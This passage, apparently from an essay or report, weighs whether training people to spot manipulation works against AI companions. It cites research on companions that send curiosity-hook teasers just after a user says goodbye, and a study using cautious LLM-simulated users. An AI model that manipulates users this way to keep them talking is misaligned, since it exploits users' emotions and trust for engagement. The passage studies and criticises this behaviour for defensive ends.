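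Training people to recognise manipulative tactics takes time, and the evidence that it works is mostly indirect. In the farewell research, the people who saw through the curiosity hook did so without any teaching, so they may have been warier to begin with. Calming people's emotions did not help them recognise false headlines, so lessons would probably have to cover specific tactics, such as a teaser sent just after a goodbye, rather than emotion in general.

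Wachowiak and colleagues tried something similar with LLM-simulated users, instructing them to be cautious and evaluate claims critically. The instruction worked nearly as well as some wardens, though several wardens did better. People are likely to forget such advice sooner than a model that has it in its prompt, especially when they are talking late at night with an AI companion they are fond of.

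Training can also make people too suspicious. A donor might dismiss a truthful appeal for famine relief as a trick. A course should therefore include honest emotional appeals and test whether people can tell them from manipulative ones. Even a good course relies on users to stay alert in every conversation, although the company could instead change the system's goodbye message once for everyone.
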